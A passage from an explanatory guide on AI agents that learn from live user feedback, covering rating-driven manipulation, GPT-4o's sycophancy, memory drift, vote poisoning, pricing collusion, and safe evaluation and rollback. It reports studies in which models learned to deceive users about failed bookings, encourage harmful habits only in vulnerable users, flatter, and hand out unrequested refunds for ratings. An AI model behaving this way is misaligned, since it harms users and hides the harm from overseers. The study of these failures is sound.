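- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had almost always behaved well outside the advice setting. No conversation lasted more than two turns, so a short planning horizon did not prevent them.

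Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by assuming that most users would not reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the details did not describe these users as gullible.

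Even such a small group can affect what a model learns. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns a reward of 1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while honest advice earns the reverse. A model that could not tell users apart would do best to give everyone honest advice, for an average reward of 0.96. A model that could tell them apart would average 1.00 by encouraging only the vulnerable users. The gain is small, but no feedback counteracts it, because the other 98% of users never see the harmful replies and so cannot vote against them. The behaviour is also easy to miss, since a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of containing no vulnerable users.

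### Why safety data and a judge did not solve it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. The model scored better on public safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence. Training on user ratings often had little effect on scores in tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, these differences from the original model disappeared.

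They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain question about harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale, and a version that trained against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the trained model still learned it from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. Users would eventually discover a false booking, but they might never realise that the assistant had talked them out of a trip to hide a failed tool.

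When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". This written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, so it cannot establish that the model intended to manipulate.

The same training produced harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic, because harmful choices reliably turned out well there. The experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings, but they don't measure how many real people would give them.

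### What real users reward

Evidence from real conversations suggests that some people approve of replies that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or that the user was handing a moral judgement or personal decision to the assistant. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

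Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or judgements in ways that went against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. Users can therefore reward a harmful conversation when they don't recognise the harm.

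Because the ratings covered whole conversations, these results do not show that users prefer the risky replies themselves, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Training on the ratings might also have less effect than the raw figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a reward for training. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, then selected the replies that a standard preference model scored highest. The model had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but selecting by its scores barely changed the share of harmful ones.

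In Meta's live test of training on heart reactions, Han and colleagues found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Influence could do the most damage in these personal settings, but they did not measure whether those users were better or worse off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings helped make one version of ChatGPT sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

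OpenAI made this update in a batch rather than having ChatGPT learn after each conversation. It trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it and released it, as it had with earlier updates since launching the model in May 2024. The reinforcement learning took place before release and combined several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that the reward signal from user ratings, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

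OpenAI released the update after its offline evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users appeared to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Those results came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the testing shared a weakness with the training. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

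OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Unlike the models in the simulated therapy chats, GPT-4o flattered people widely, which probably helped OpenAI notice the fault within days. If a model had flattered only a small, vulnerable group, the fault could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

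### Drift through memory

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from feedback even if its weights never change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store past actions with their ratings and retrieve similar cases for each new request. In their main example, a customer-service agent starts to offer refunds that nobody has requested because past refunds brought high ratings. The customers are pleased, but the rating doesn't include what the refunds cost the company.

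In one test, an agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers checked its behaviour on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

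Memory allows such abrupt changes because a single stored case can be added in full to the model's input whenever a similar request arrives. A policy-gradient update with a small step size would usually have averaged that case's rating with many others. Shao and colleagues found a more gradual decline in models that updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated themselves.

The researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance to see how widespread the weakness was. In each case, the agent's memory contained past successes that pointed to a harmful shortcut. For example, a medical agent that had earned good ratings by reassuring people told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, but never without the memories. Because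 the researchers wrote the memories to mislead, the figure measures how susceptible the models were, not how often an ordinary memory would cause harm.

Telling the agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. Storing each action's cost beside its rating would be a better fix for the refund problem. The operator can also find and delete the memory of the refund that started the problem.

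Operators still need to look for such changes over many conversations. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions.

### Users who corrupt the feedback on purpose

Some users may vote dishonestly to change how the agent treats everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. The researchers trained small open models on a mix of honest and corrupted votes, then tested whether the models favoured false statements or insecure code.

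About 100 corrupted votes, even among 10,000 honest ones, had a measurable effect when the model had to choose between two statements. The number of corrupted votes mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the corrupted votes all push the model in the same direction, while most honest votes concern other subjects and do not counteract them. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

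An attacker might therefore need far fewer than the 62,500 corrupted votes calculated earlier for a batch of a million, but Hillel and colleagues did not test a batch close to that size.

The effect was much weaker when the models answered freely. False facts seldom appeared in their answers unless there were thousands of corrupted votes, though insecure coding habits carried over more easily. Similarly, in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained on preference data that was 10% corrupt learned to rate the attacker's preferred answers more highly, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. These results suggest that corrupting a model's judgement is easier than controlling what it writes. But an agent that uses a corrupted judgement to choose between two actions could do harm without writing anything false.

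Hillel and colleagues did not test a defence. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates, which are mathematical limits on how much damage an attacker can do, even one who adapts as the system learns. The researchers tested them on a model that learned to predict helpfulness ratings from a weighted sum of a fixed language model's features, so a certificate for it would not cover updates to a full language model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who reverse votes in the data used by a common preference-training method. A defence against reversed votes leaves open how to handle an attacker who also chooses the prompts.

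### Pricing agents that learn from one another

In a market, an agent's environment can include other learning agents. The agent's profit from a price depends on what competitors charge, and their pricing programs may be learning from the agent's prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

In their main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products. Each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices after seeing both firms' previous prices. The agents could not communicate, and their only reward was their own firm's profit. Calvano and colleagues measured the result with

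Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means competitive profit, and 1 means monopoly profit. The agents reached about 0.85. In the simulated market, that is a profit of about 0.320 per firm per period, compared with 0.223 under competition and 0.338 under monopoly.

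The agents also seemed to have learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut its rival for a single period, the rival lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Such punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. If both firms are charging the monopoly price, the best price cut would raise one firm's profit from 0.338 to 0.412 for one period, a gain of 0.074. If the rival's response brought both firms down to the competitive price for just the next period, the firm would lose 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting at the experiment's factor of 0.95.

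Critics dispute how far these results apply to real markets, partly because the agents learned slowly. They needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle on their strategies, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Firms could train their agents in a simulator first, but the agents would then meet rivals that had learned under different conditions. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analysed how the algorithm works and concluded that it gave no immediate reason for alarm.

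Prices also depend on the learning rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared agents that updated only the value of the price they had charged with agents that also worked out what other prices would have earned. Agents using the first rule often kept prices high, while those using the second came much closer to competitive prices. Some high prices may therefore persist because agents have not learned that a cut would be profitable, rather than because they have learned that rivals would punish it. Customers pay more in either case, but the failure to learn is easier to fix. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, Δ also fell as the number of firms rose, to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

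Evidence from real markets is less direct. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, and they could not see how the software learned. Their results are consistent with the software weakening competition, but do not show that it learned to collude as the simulated agents did.

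A more accurate reward would not solve the pricing problem, because each firm wants its agent to increase profit, and the reward does not account for the customers who bear the cost.

### What each remedy gives up

When the reward comes from users, one remedy is to ask them for a rating after they have seen the consequences of the agent's advice. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a faster version in which a model simulates the outcome of following the advice, such as whether a product meets the buyer's needs, before a person or another model rates it. Rating the advice after its outcome is known removes the agent's incentive to raise false hopes, but waiting for real outcomes takes time and the simulation can be wrong. Later ratings also miss harm if the user's judgement has changed. The viewer who now prefers gossip may sincerely approve of the recommendations. Sharma and colleagues found that most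 users who had acted on distorted beliefs continued to believe them, so asking those users again would not have corrected the reward.

Limiting each person's influence addresses a different problem, which is that people can exaggerate their preferences to get the result they want. Suppose four people want replies of 100 words and a fifth wants 200. If the agent uses the average, the fifth person can get 200 by claiming to want 600. If it uses the median, the result stays at 100 whatever that person claims. But the median doesn't reflect how much people care. If three people would each gain 1 from short replies and two would each gain 10 from long ones, using the median leads to short replies, for a total gain of 3 instead of 20.

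Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this trade-off is general. With one existing training method, a single dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, cannot guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k raters, which is 1% for 100 raters. Their median method does much better under extra assumptions, but it is only approximately strategyproof. It needs a policy that can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently, and enough data to estimate each rater's preferences separately. Most chatbot users give too few ratings for such estimates. A cap on votes per account is easier to apply, though an attacker can open more accounts.

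An operator could also penalise the agent for changing people's preferences. In the two-evening example, gossip raises the user's chance of finishing a gossip clip by 0.3. Subtracting λ × 0.3 from the total reward makes documentaries the better choice if λ is above about 0.33. Over ten evenings, λ must be above about 5.7, because the narrowed taste keeps raising the reward on later evenings. The penalty would also discourage welcome changes, such as helping someone to enjoy mathematics. To apply it fairly, the app would need to know how the user's taste would have changed without its recommendations. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal for this kind of problem is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

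Finally, the operator can keep some feedback out of training. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment that the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe wrote after the GPT-4o update, saying that including any thumbs-up data was risky. Leaving it out gives up easily collected information about what people like. Thumbs-down ratings can still help the operator find faults, since OpenAI notes that they usually mean something went wrong.

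Operators can still use feedback kept out of training to judge a new version. Han and colleagues used their model for predicting heart reactions to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not trained on hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that followed in live tests. But if the operator always releases the version with the most predicted hearts, hearts again shape the chatbot's behaviour, though more slowly. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

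## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

An update can raise an agent's reward but make the agent worse, as happened with the farewells of Meta's chatbot and the flattery of GPT-4o. Operators therefore need to test each new version before most people use it, monitor it afterwards, and keep a way to undo it. This all requires records that the system must keep from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

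### Recording enough to rebuild a decision

A log of states, actions, rewards and action probabilities is enough to estimate how another policy would have performed. To find out why the agent made a strange choice three months ago, engineers also have to rerun the same policy on the same inputs with the same random numbers.

For Oralytics, Trella and colleagues saved the seeds for random number generation, the code version, and the raw sensor data used to compute every reward. They advise other teams to also save each policy update and its training data. The saved state has to be the one the agent used to choose its action. At MSN, Agarwal and colleagues found that separate programs could change readers' browsing histories and click statistics, so a value looked up later might differ from the one used in the decision. They correctly identified the cause of one faulty model only after they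 could fully reproduce the live run.

For a language-model agent, the inputs include any memories and tool results in the prompt. The log should also record the text the model produced, because a busy server can produce different text from the same weights.

Behdin and colleagues advise operators to treat checkpoints as evolving rather than as separate versions. This suits an agent that changes constantly, but it is poor advice for record-keeping, because without numbered versions nobody can tell which policy made a decision or restore that policy.

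### Judging a new policy from old records

Recorded probabilities let engineers estimate a new policy's average reward without running it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [π_new(aₖ|sₖ)/pₖ] rₖ

Here n is the number of records, and pₖ is the logged probability of the action in record k. This is the inverse-probability estimator.

Suppose the help desk sends the link to a random 5% of customers, and the team wants to estimate how well a policy that always sends it would do. Among 1,000 records, about 50 customers received the link, and it solved the problem for 12 or 13 of them. The logged probability of sending the link is 0.05, so each success counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The other 950 records count as zero because the new policy would never take those actions. With an average of 12.5 successes, the estimate is 12.5 × 20/1,000 = 25%, which is the link's true success rate.

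The estimate is right on average but noisy, since one extra success adds 2 percentage points. Its standard error is about 7 points, compared with 1.4 if all 1,000 customers had received the link. The standard error would be about 16 points at a logged probability of 0.01, where each success counts as 100, and 3.4 points at 0.2, where each counts as 5. An agent can limit how far one record moves the result by keeping every action's probability above a minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, no record counts more than ten times.

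The minimum probability has to apply when the agent chooses an action. An analyst can limit the weights afterwards by entering a larger probability in the formula, but this distorts the estimate. If the true probability was 0.02 and the analyst enters 0.05, each success counts as 20 instead of 50, and a success rate of 25% is estimated as 10%.

A team can use one log to test many policies. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that evaluating a billion policies this way takes no more data than running 21 ordinary live tests. But a team that picks the policy with the highest estimate faces maximisation bias again. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) therefore requires that the policy under test not depend on the records used to score it. The team can split the log, train or choose the policy on one part, and score it on the other.

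### Adding a prediction to reduce the noise

Another way to judge a policy is to train a model that predicts the reward of each action, r̂(s,a), and average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This is less noisy, but any error in the model carries over to the result. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two approaches:

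V̂ = (1/n) Σ { r̂(sₖ,π_new) + [π_new(aₖ|sₖ)/pₖ] (rₖ − r̂(sₖ,aₖ)) }

The first term is the reward model's prediction for the new policy. The second corrects that prediction wherever the log has a real outcome to compare it with. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the reward model is correct.

Suppose the model predicts that the link solves 24% of problems. Each customer who got another reply now adds 0.24 to the total instead of zero. A success with the link adds 0.24 + 20 × 0.76 = 15.44, and a failure adds 0.24 − 20 × 0.24 = −4.56. The average is still 25%, but the standard error for 1,000 records falls from 7 points to 6. The gain is small because each customer's outcome remains hard to predict. For a reply that solves 90% of problems, a good model would cut the standard error from 13 points to 4.

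A learning agent's policy changes while its log is being recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the doubly robust estimate of a new policy's value is still correct on average if each record includes the probability with which the agent chose the action at the time. The estimate is most precise when the new policy acts much like the old one. A learning agent gradually stops taking actions that look poor for a given kind of user, so its log provides less evidence about them over time.

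Even a precise estimate describes only the period of the log, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that it predicts future performance only if the environment stays the same. Sequences of actions are much harder to evaluate than single actions because their weights are multiplied together, as they are for the tokens of a long response. After only two actions, each logged with probability 0.05, one success can count as 400 successes. Old records are therefore useful for rejecting weak candidates for a help desk with three replies, but they are rarely enough to determine whether a coding agent has improved.

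### Testing on live users

The usual live test, an A/B test, assigns users at random to the old or the new version over the same period. Both groups then face the same holidays and software faults. The number of decisions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a rise from 30% to 30.3%, each group needs about 370,000 decisions. A rise to 33% would need only about 3,800.

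At 1,000 customers a day, the help desk would need two years to detect the smaller rise. A service with a million decisions a day could detect it in about 18 hours, but if it updated its policy 12 times a day, each version would be live for only two hours. Cursor Tab gets enough requests for such a test in under three minutes. However, one programmer's requests resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people, and three minutes of traffic covers only the programmers working at that time. More traffic also doesn't shorten the wait for slow outcomes, such as whether code stays in place.

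Frequent testing also produces false improvements. If a team makes 12 worthless updates a day and tests each one properly, about two a week will look significantly better by chance.

An operator who updates often can test the learning process instead of fully testing each version. For several weeks, one group of users gets the agent that keeps learning and another gets a frozen copy, as in Microsoft's test of its support bot. Each update then needs only a quick test for serious harm. About 3,500 decisions per group are enough to detect a fall in a rate from 30% to 27%.

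### Why Lyft alternated its algorithms by time

An A/B test fails when the two groups affect each other. Lyft's learning algorithm sends drivers towards places where riders will soon need them, and those drivers can serve riders in either group. Suppose better positioning cuts the share of requests without a driver from 10% to 8% across a city. If only half of the riders' matches use the new algorithm, the share may fall to 8% in both halves, and the test will show no benefit.

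Azagirre and colleagues switched the new algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time, in what is called a time-split or switchback experiment. In their simplified example, a random draw decides whether the new algorithm runs from midnight to 1 am on Monday, and the next hour uses the other algorithm. All assignments reverse the next week, so that each hour of the week occurs once with each algorithm. Each region has its own draws. The team discarded data from just before and just after each switch.

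Switching between algorithms was a problem because each one started with drivers where the previous one had left them. The new algorithm could move drivers only by giving them trips, so most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. To measure its full effect, Lyft would have needed periods of more than four hours. A week contains fewer than 42 such periods per region, compared with 168 one-hour periods, so the test would have had to run longer.

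After a month of switching in 2021, across all the places where Lyft operated, Azagirre and colleagues reported these changes:

| Measure | Change with the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders cancelled | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | More than $30 million a year |

Lyft then released the algorithm everywhere. The revenue figure comes from the company's internal models, and the published account gives no margins of error or starting rates. The evidence for the algorithm as a whole is still strong, because the test compared the algorithms under similar conditions and the measures agree. The evidence for learning after release is weaker, because the new algorithm both looked ahead to a driver's later earnings and updated its estimates in real time. A version that looked ahead with fixed estimates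 might have produced part of the gain. The test also cannot reveal slow effects, such as drivers leaving Lyft, because everyone experienced both algorithms.

### Whether the Oralytics agent had really learned

An agent can appear to have learned when it has only reacted to noise. During the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues tracked the algorithm's estimate of how much a prompt helps in a particular situation, divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. A steady rise in this ratio looks like learning, but because brushing varies a lot from day to day, a few good sessions after prompts can push the estimate up even if prompts do nothing.

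To find out how often this would happen, Trella and colleagues fitted a model of brushing behaviour to each of the 72 participants with usable data. They then simulated the whole trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. If the estimate from the real trial moved well outside the range of the simulated estimates, noise was an unlikely explanation.

The analysis covered 16 situations, defined by whether it was morning or evening, whether recent brushing was poor or good, whether recent prompts were few or several, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. In one evening situation, participants had recently averaged 28 seconds of brushing, had received prompts 20% of the time and had not opened the app. The algorithm learned that a prompt helped them, and the simulations supported this. In one morning situation, participants had averaged 100 seconds, had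 received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. The algorithm learned that a prompt did not help them.

In a third case, an equally promising result was probably due to chance. The estimated benefit of a morning prompt rose during the trial for poor brushers who had not opened the app and had received prompts 45% of the time, but the estimate often rose by a similar amount in simulations with no true effect.

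With 16 situations, about one would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance, so a single pass would have been weak evidence. The simulations also depend on models fitted to the trial's own data. The test shows only that the algorithm had learned something. The algorithm sent prompts to every participant, so the trial could not show whether they brushed better than they would have with prompts sent at random.

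### Releasing in stages

When a version has passed its tests, the operator can release it to a small share of users while the rest keep the old version. If nothing goes wrong, the operator can increase the share. Each person should stay with one version, or the effects of the two will mix. The table shows what the operator would learn from one day at each stage, for a service with a million decisions a day and a success rate of 30%.

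| Share of users with the new version | Smallest change the test would probably detect | Extra failures if the new version is 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 points | 300 |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.3 points | 15,000 |

A one-day release at 1% is enough to reveal the 3-point fall, and it causes 300 failures instead of the 30,000 that a full release would cause. Rare harm, such as the reset that deletes files, can still go unnoticed. Damage that occurs once in 100,000 decisions has only a 10% chance of appearing that day.

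Staged release conflicts with fast learning. A version that spends a day at each of three stages takes three days to reach everyone, while Jackson and colleagues can release a new version of Composer every five hours. If Composer were released in these stages, most user reactions during the three days would be to older versions, so the training data would no longer be on-policy. An operator who updates every few hours has to rely more on automatic tests before release, such as Cursor's, and on being able to restore the previous version quickly. That is reasonable when a programmer can reject a bad edit, but not when a mistake is permanent.

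### When to pause learning

Monitoring should lead to a definite response, and the operator can choose the responses before release:

- If the software cannot read the state, or the policy returns a probability outside its limits, a fallback chooses the action.
- If rewards stop arriving, or one action starts to lose more of them than the others, the current policy keeps running but the updates stop.
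- If a statistic outside the reward crosses a preset limit, as Composer's rate of edits might have done, the updates stop while staff read a sample of cases.
- If the new version does clearly worse than an older one on the same day's users, the operator restores the older one.

Each limit has to allow for random variation. With 1,000 customers a day and a true success rate of 30%, the help desk's daily rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. An alarm set at 27.1%, two standard errors below normal, would go off by chance about every six weeks. An alarm set at 25.7%, three standard errors below normal, would go off by chance about once in two years. But if the true rate fell to 27%, the lower alarm would take about six days to go off. The team could use the higher limit to alert staff and the lower one to stop the updates automatically.

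An agent's success rate can fall because the agent has changed or because the world has. Having a frozen version serve a few customers helps distinguish the two. If the frozen version's success rate falls too, the cause is probably outside the agent, and pausing updates would only delay its recovery. If only the learning version gets worse, its updates are the likely cause.

Behdin and colleagues suggest introducing artificial changes during development, such as altered rewards or distorted observations, to see how the agent adapts. These changes can also test the alarms. In a simulation, the help-desk team could mark a day's unanswered surveys as successes and check that the updates stop before the policy changes much.

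### What failed during the Oralytics trial

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures in such a system can spread quickly and silently. The Oralytics team prepared three fallbacks:

- **A stored schedule.** Each morning, the software chose prompts for the next 70 days, not only for that day, and the participant's app saved the schedule when it next connected. If no new schedule arrived, the app followed the old one. Choices for the first two weeks used the latest information about the person, and later ones were coin flips.
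- **A coin flip.** If the software could not build a schedule from the policy, it gave every prompt a probability of 0.5.
- **Leaving data out.** If a data point was malformed or incomplete, the software stored it but did not use it in updates.

Trella and colleagues published a record of the failures that affected the algorithm:

| Date | Failure | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
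| 30 October 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Coin flip |
| 16–17 November 2023 | Algorithm unavailable | 23 | Stored schedule |
| 17 November 2023 | Algorithm could not read its database | 1 | Coin flip |
| 25–30 November 2023 | App data missing | 1 | Data left out |
| 15–16 December 2023 | App data missing | 1 | Data left out |
| 24–25 January 2024 | Algorithm unavailable | 24 | Stored schedule |
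| 21 February 2024 | Algorithm could not read its database | 5 | Coin flip |

The stored schedule helped the most people, because it worked even when the algorithm was completely unavailable. Decisions made by coin flip have a known probability, so researchers can still use them to evaluate other policies, as long as the log records 0.5 instead of the probability the policy would have used.

One of the gaps in the app data appeared as more people joined the trial. The algorithm sent more requests than the central software would accept, and some went unanswered. The developers fixed this by requesting data more efficiently. They had not found the cause of the database failures when they described the trial's monitoring.

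The monitoring system sorts problems into three levels of severity. Red problems, such as sending far too many prompts or a database failing to save, harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising its choices. Green problems need documentation so that researchers can allow for them in their analysis. Red and yellow problems trigger an automatic email to the developers.

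Fallbacks can reduce a problem's severity from red to yellow. If the algorithm crashes and a coin flip decides whether to send each prompt, participants still get prompts while the developers repair it. Fallbacks don't work for every problem. A coin flip can't recover a record that the database failed to save, and a check on the number of prompts per week can find an excess only after the week is over.

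The fallbacks did not cover two incidents. In one, the central software stopped waiting before receiving everyone's schedule and sent some participants a blank one. Staff noticed that few people had prompts scheduled, and the developers fixed the fault the next business day. The stored schedule probably didn't help because the blank one had replaced it. A check that a new schedule contains prompts would have kept the old one in place.

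The other problem was an engineering fault that saved the data of 7 of the 79 participants (9%) incorrectly, so the researchers could not use it. The trial was already short of data, and this fault probably lost more of it than all the listed failures combined. Fallbacks kept the prompts coming, but only regular checks that someone could read and analyse the saved records would have protected the data.

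In MiWaves, the related cannabis trial, the algorithm crashed partway through a daily update because its computer ran out of memory. The software had not yet marked the update as successful, so it restarted with the previous policy, and the update went through the next day. If the software had overwritten the old policy during the update, it might have restarted with an incomplete one.

### What a restored checkpoint leaves behind

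Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier policy only if the operator saved everything that affects the agent's choices, including its written memory, its counts of past trials and its filters. If the operator restores Sunday's weights but keeps Thursday's memory, the assistant may behave differently from how it did on either day.

After a team restores an earlier policy, the log still contains the data collected since that policy was saved. Suppose that on Monday a software error starts to mark every unanswered help-desk survey as a success, and staff notice on Thursday. They can restore Sunday's policy within minutes. But if the agent trains on its full log, as Oralytics did every week, the next update will reproduce the fault. Before that update, the team has to correct the error and either recalculate the rewards from the original surveys or leave out the affected days. Records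 of bad actions with correct rewards can stay, because the agent learns from them what to avoid.

Restoring an earlier policy does not return people and places to their earlier state either. A customer who lost files has still lost them, and a viewer whose taste has narrowed will still prefer gossip to documentaries. After each switch between algorithms, Lyft's drivers were still where the previous one had sent them. Even if nobody suffered lasting harm, the restored policy may perform worse than it did before, because it faces a situation that the faulty version helped to create.

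Conditions may also have changed since the last good checkpoint, for reasons unrelated to the faulty update. If a redesign on Tuesday made the instructions less useful, the policy saved on Sunday will send too many of them. A simple fallback may then work better than the checkpoint. Staff can also use the log to find everyone who dealt with the faulty version and contact those who may need help.

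### Drift that passes every test

An operator usually compares each new version with the one it replaces, so small losses can add up. If the help desk accepts any version that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last, 12 releases could lower its success rate from 30% to 24% without any of them failing a test. Medical researchers call a similar decline across a series of drug trials bio-creep.

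Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for software that diagnoses patients. They measured the share of ill people the software identified and the share of healthy people it cleared. An update passed if the tests showed that neither measure had fallen by more than 5 points and that at least one had improved.

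In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each version could pass, but after two such updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the approximate level of both measures at the end:

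| Version that each update had to match | Steady decline | Early improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| The first version | 78% | 75% |
| Every approved version | 78% | 80% |
| No updates allowed | 79% | 70% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version failed in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the first version failed in the second simulation, because the software had improved so much that an update could be much worse than the latest version and still beat the first. Comparing it with every approved version worked in both simulations. That rule also made individual tests stricter, to limit the expected number of bad approvals in a series of updates.

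The stricter rule slows down real progress. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the software averaged 75% over the simulation, compared with 77% when updates had to match only the latest version. The rule also depends on stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues alternated which version performed better, the rule approved updates that looked good only temporarily. The software ended at 63%, while the original version would have reached 77%. A learning agent is most useful when conditions change, but past test results are then least reliable, so the operator has to keep repeating the comparison on current users.

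The help desk could do this by giving 5% of customers a fixed reference version and the other 95% the learning version. With 50 reference customers a day, the team would need about 38 days to detect that the learning version had become 3 points worse. That is too slow to catch a bad release but fast enough to catch gradual drift. The team should also compare the two versions on statistics that the reward doesn't include, since these can drift while the success rate holds steady. Limits that a regulator requires in advance can be set relative to the same fixed version.

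The reference version needs replacing occasionally because, after a software redesign, an old version may perform so badly that almost any update beats it. If the agent chose the replacement automatically, it could build the drift into the new reference. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. An agent that updates several times a day would need more frequent reviews, and each should compare the current version with both the original and the best version since.
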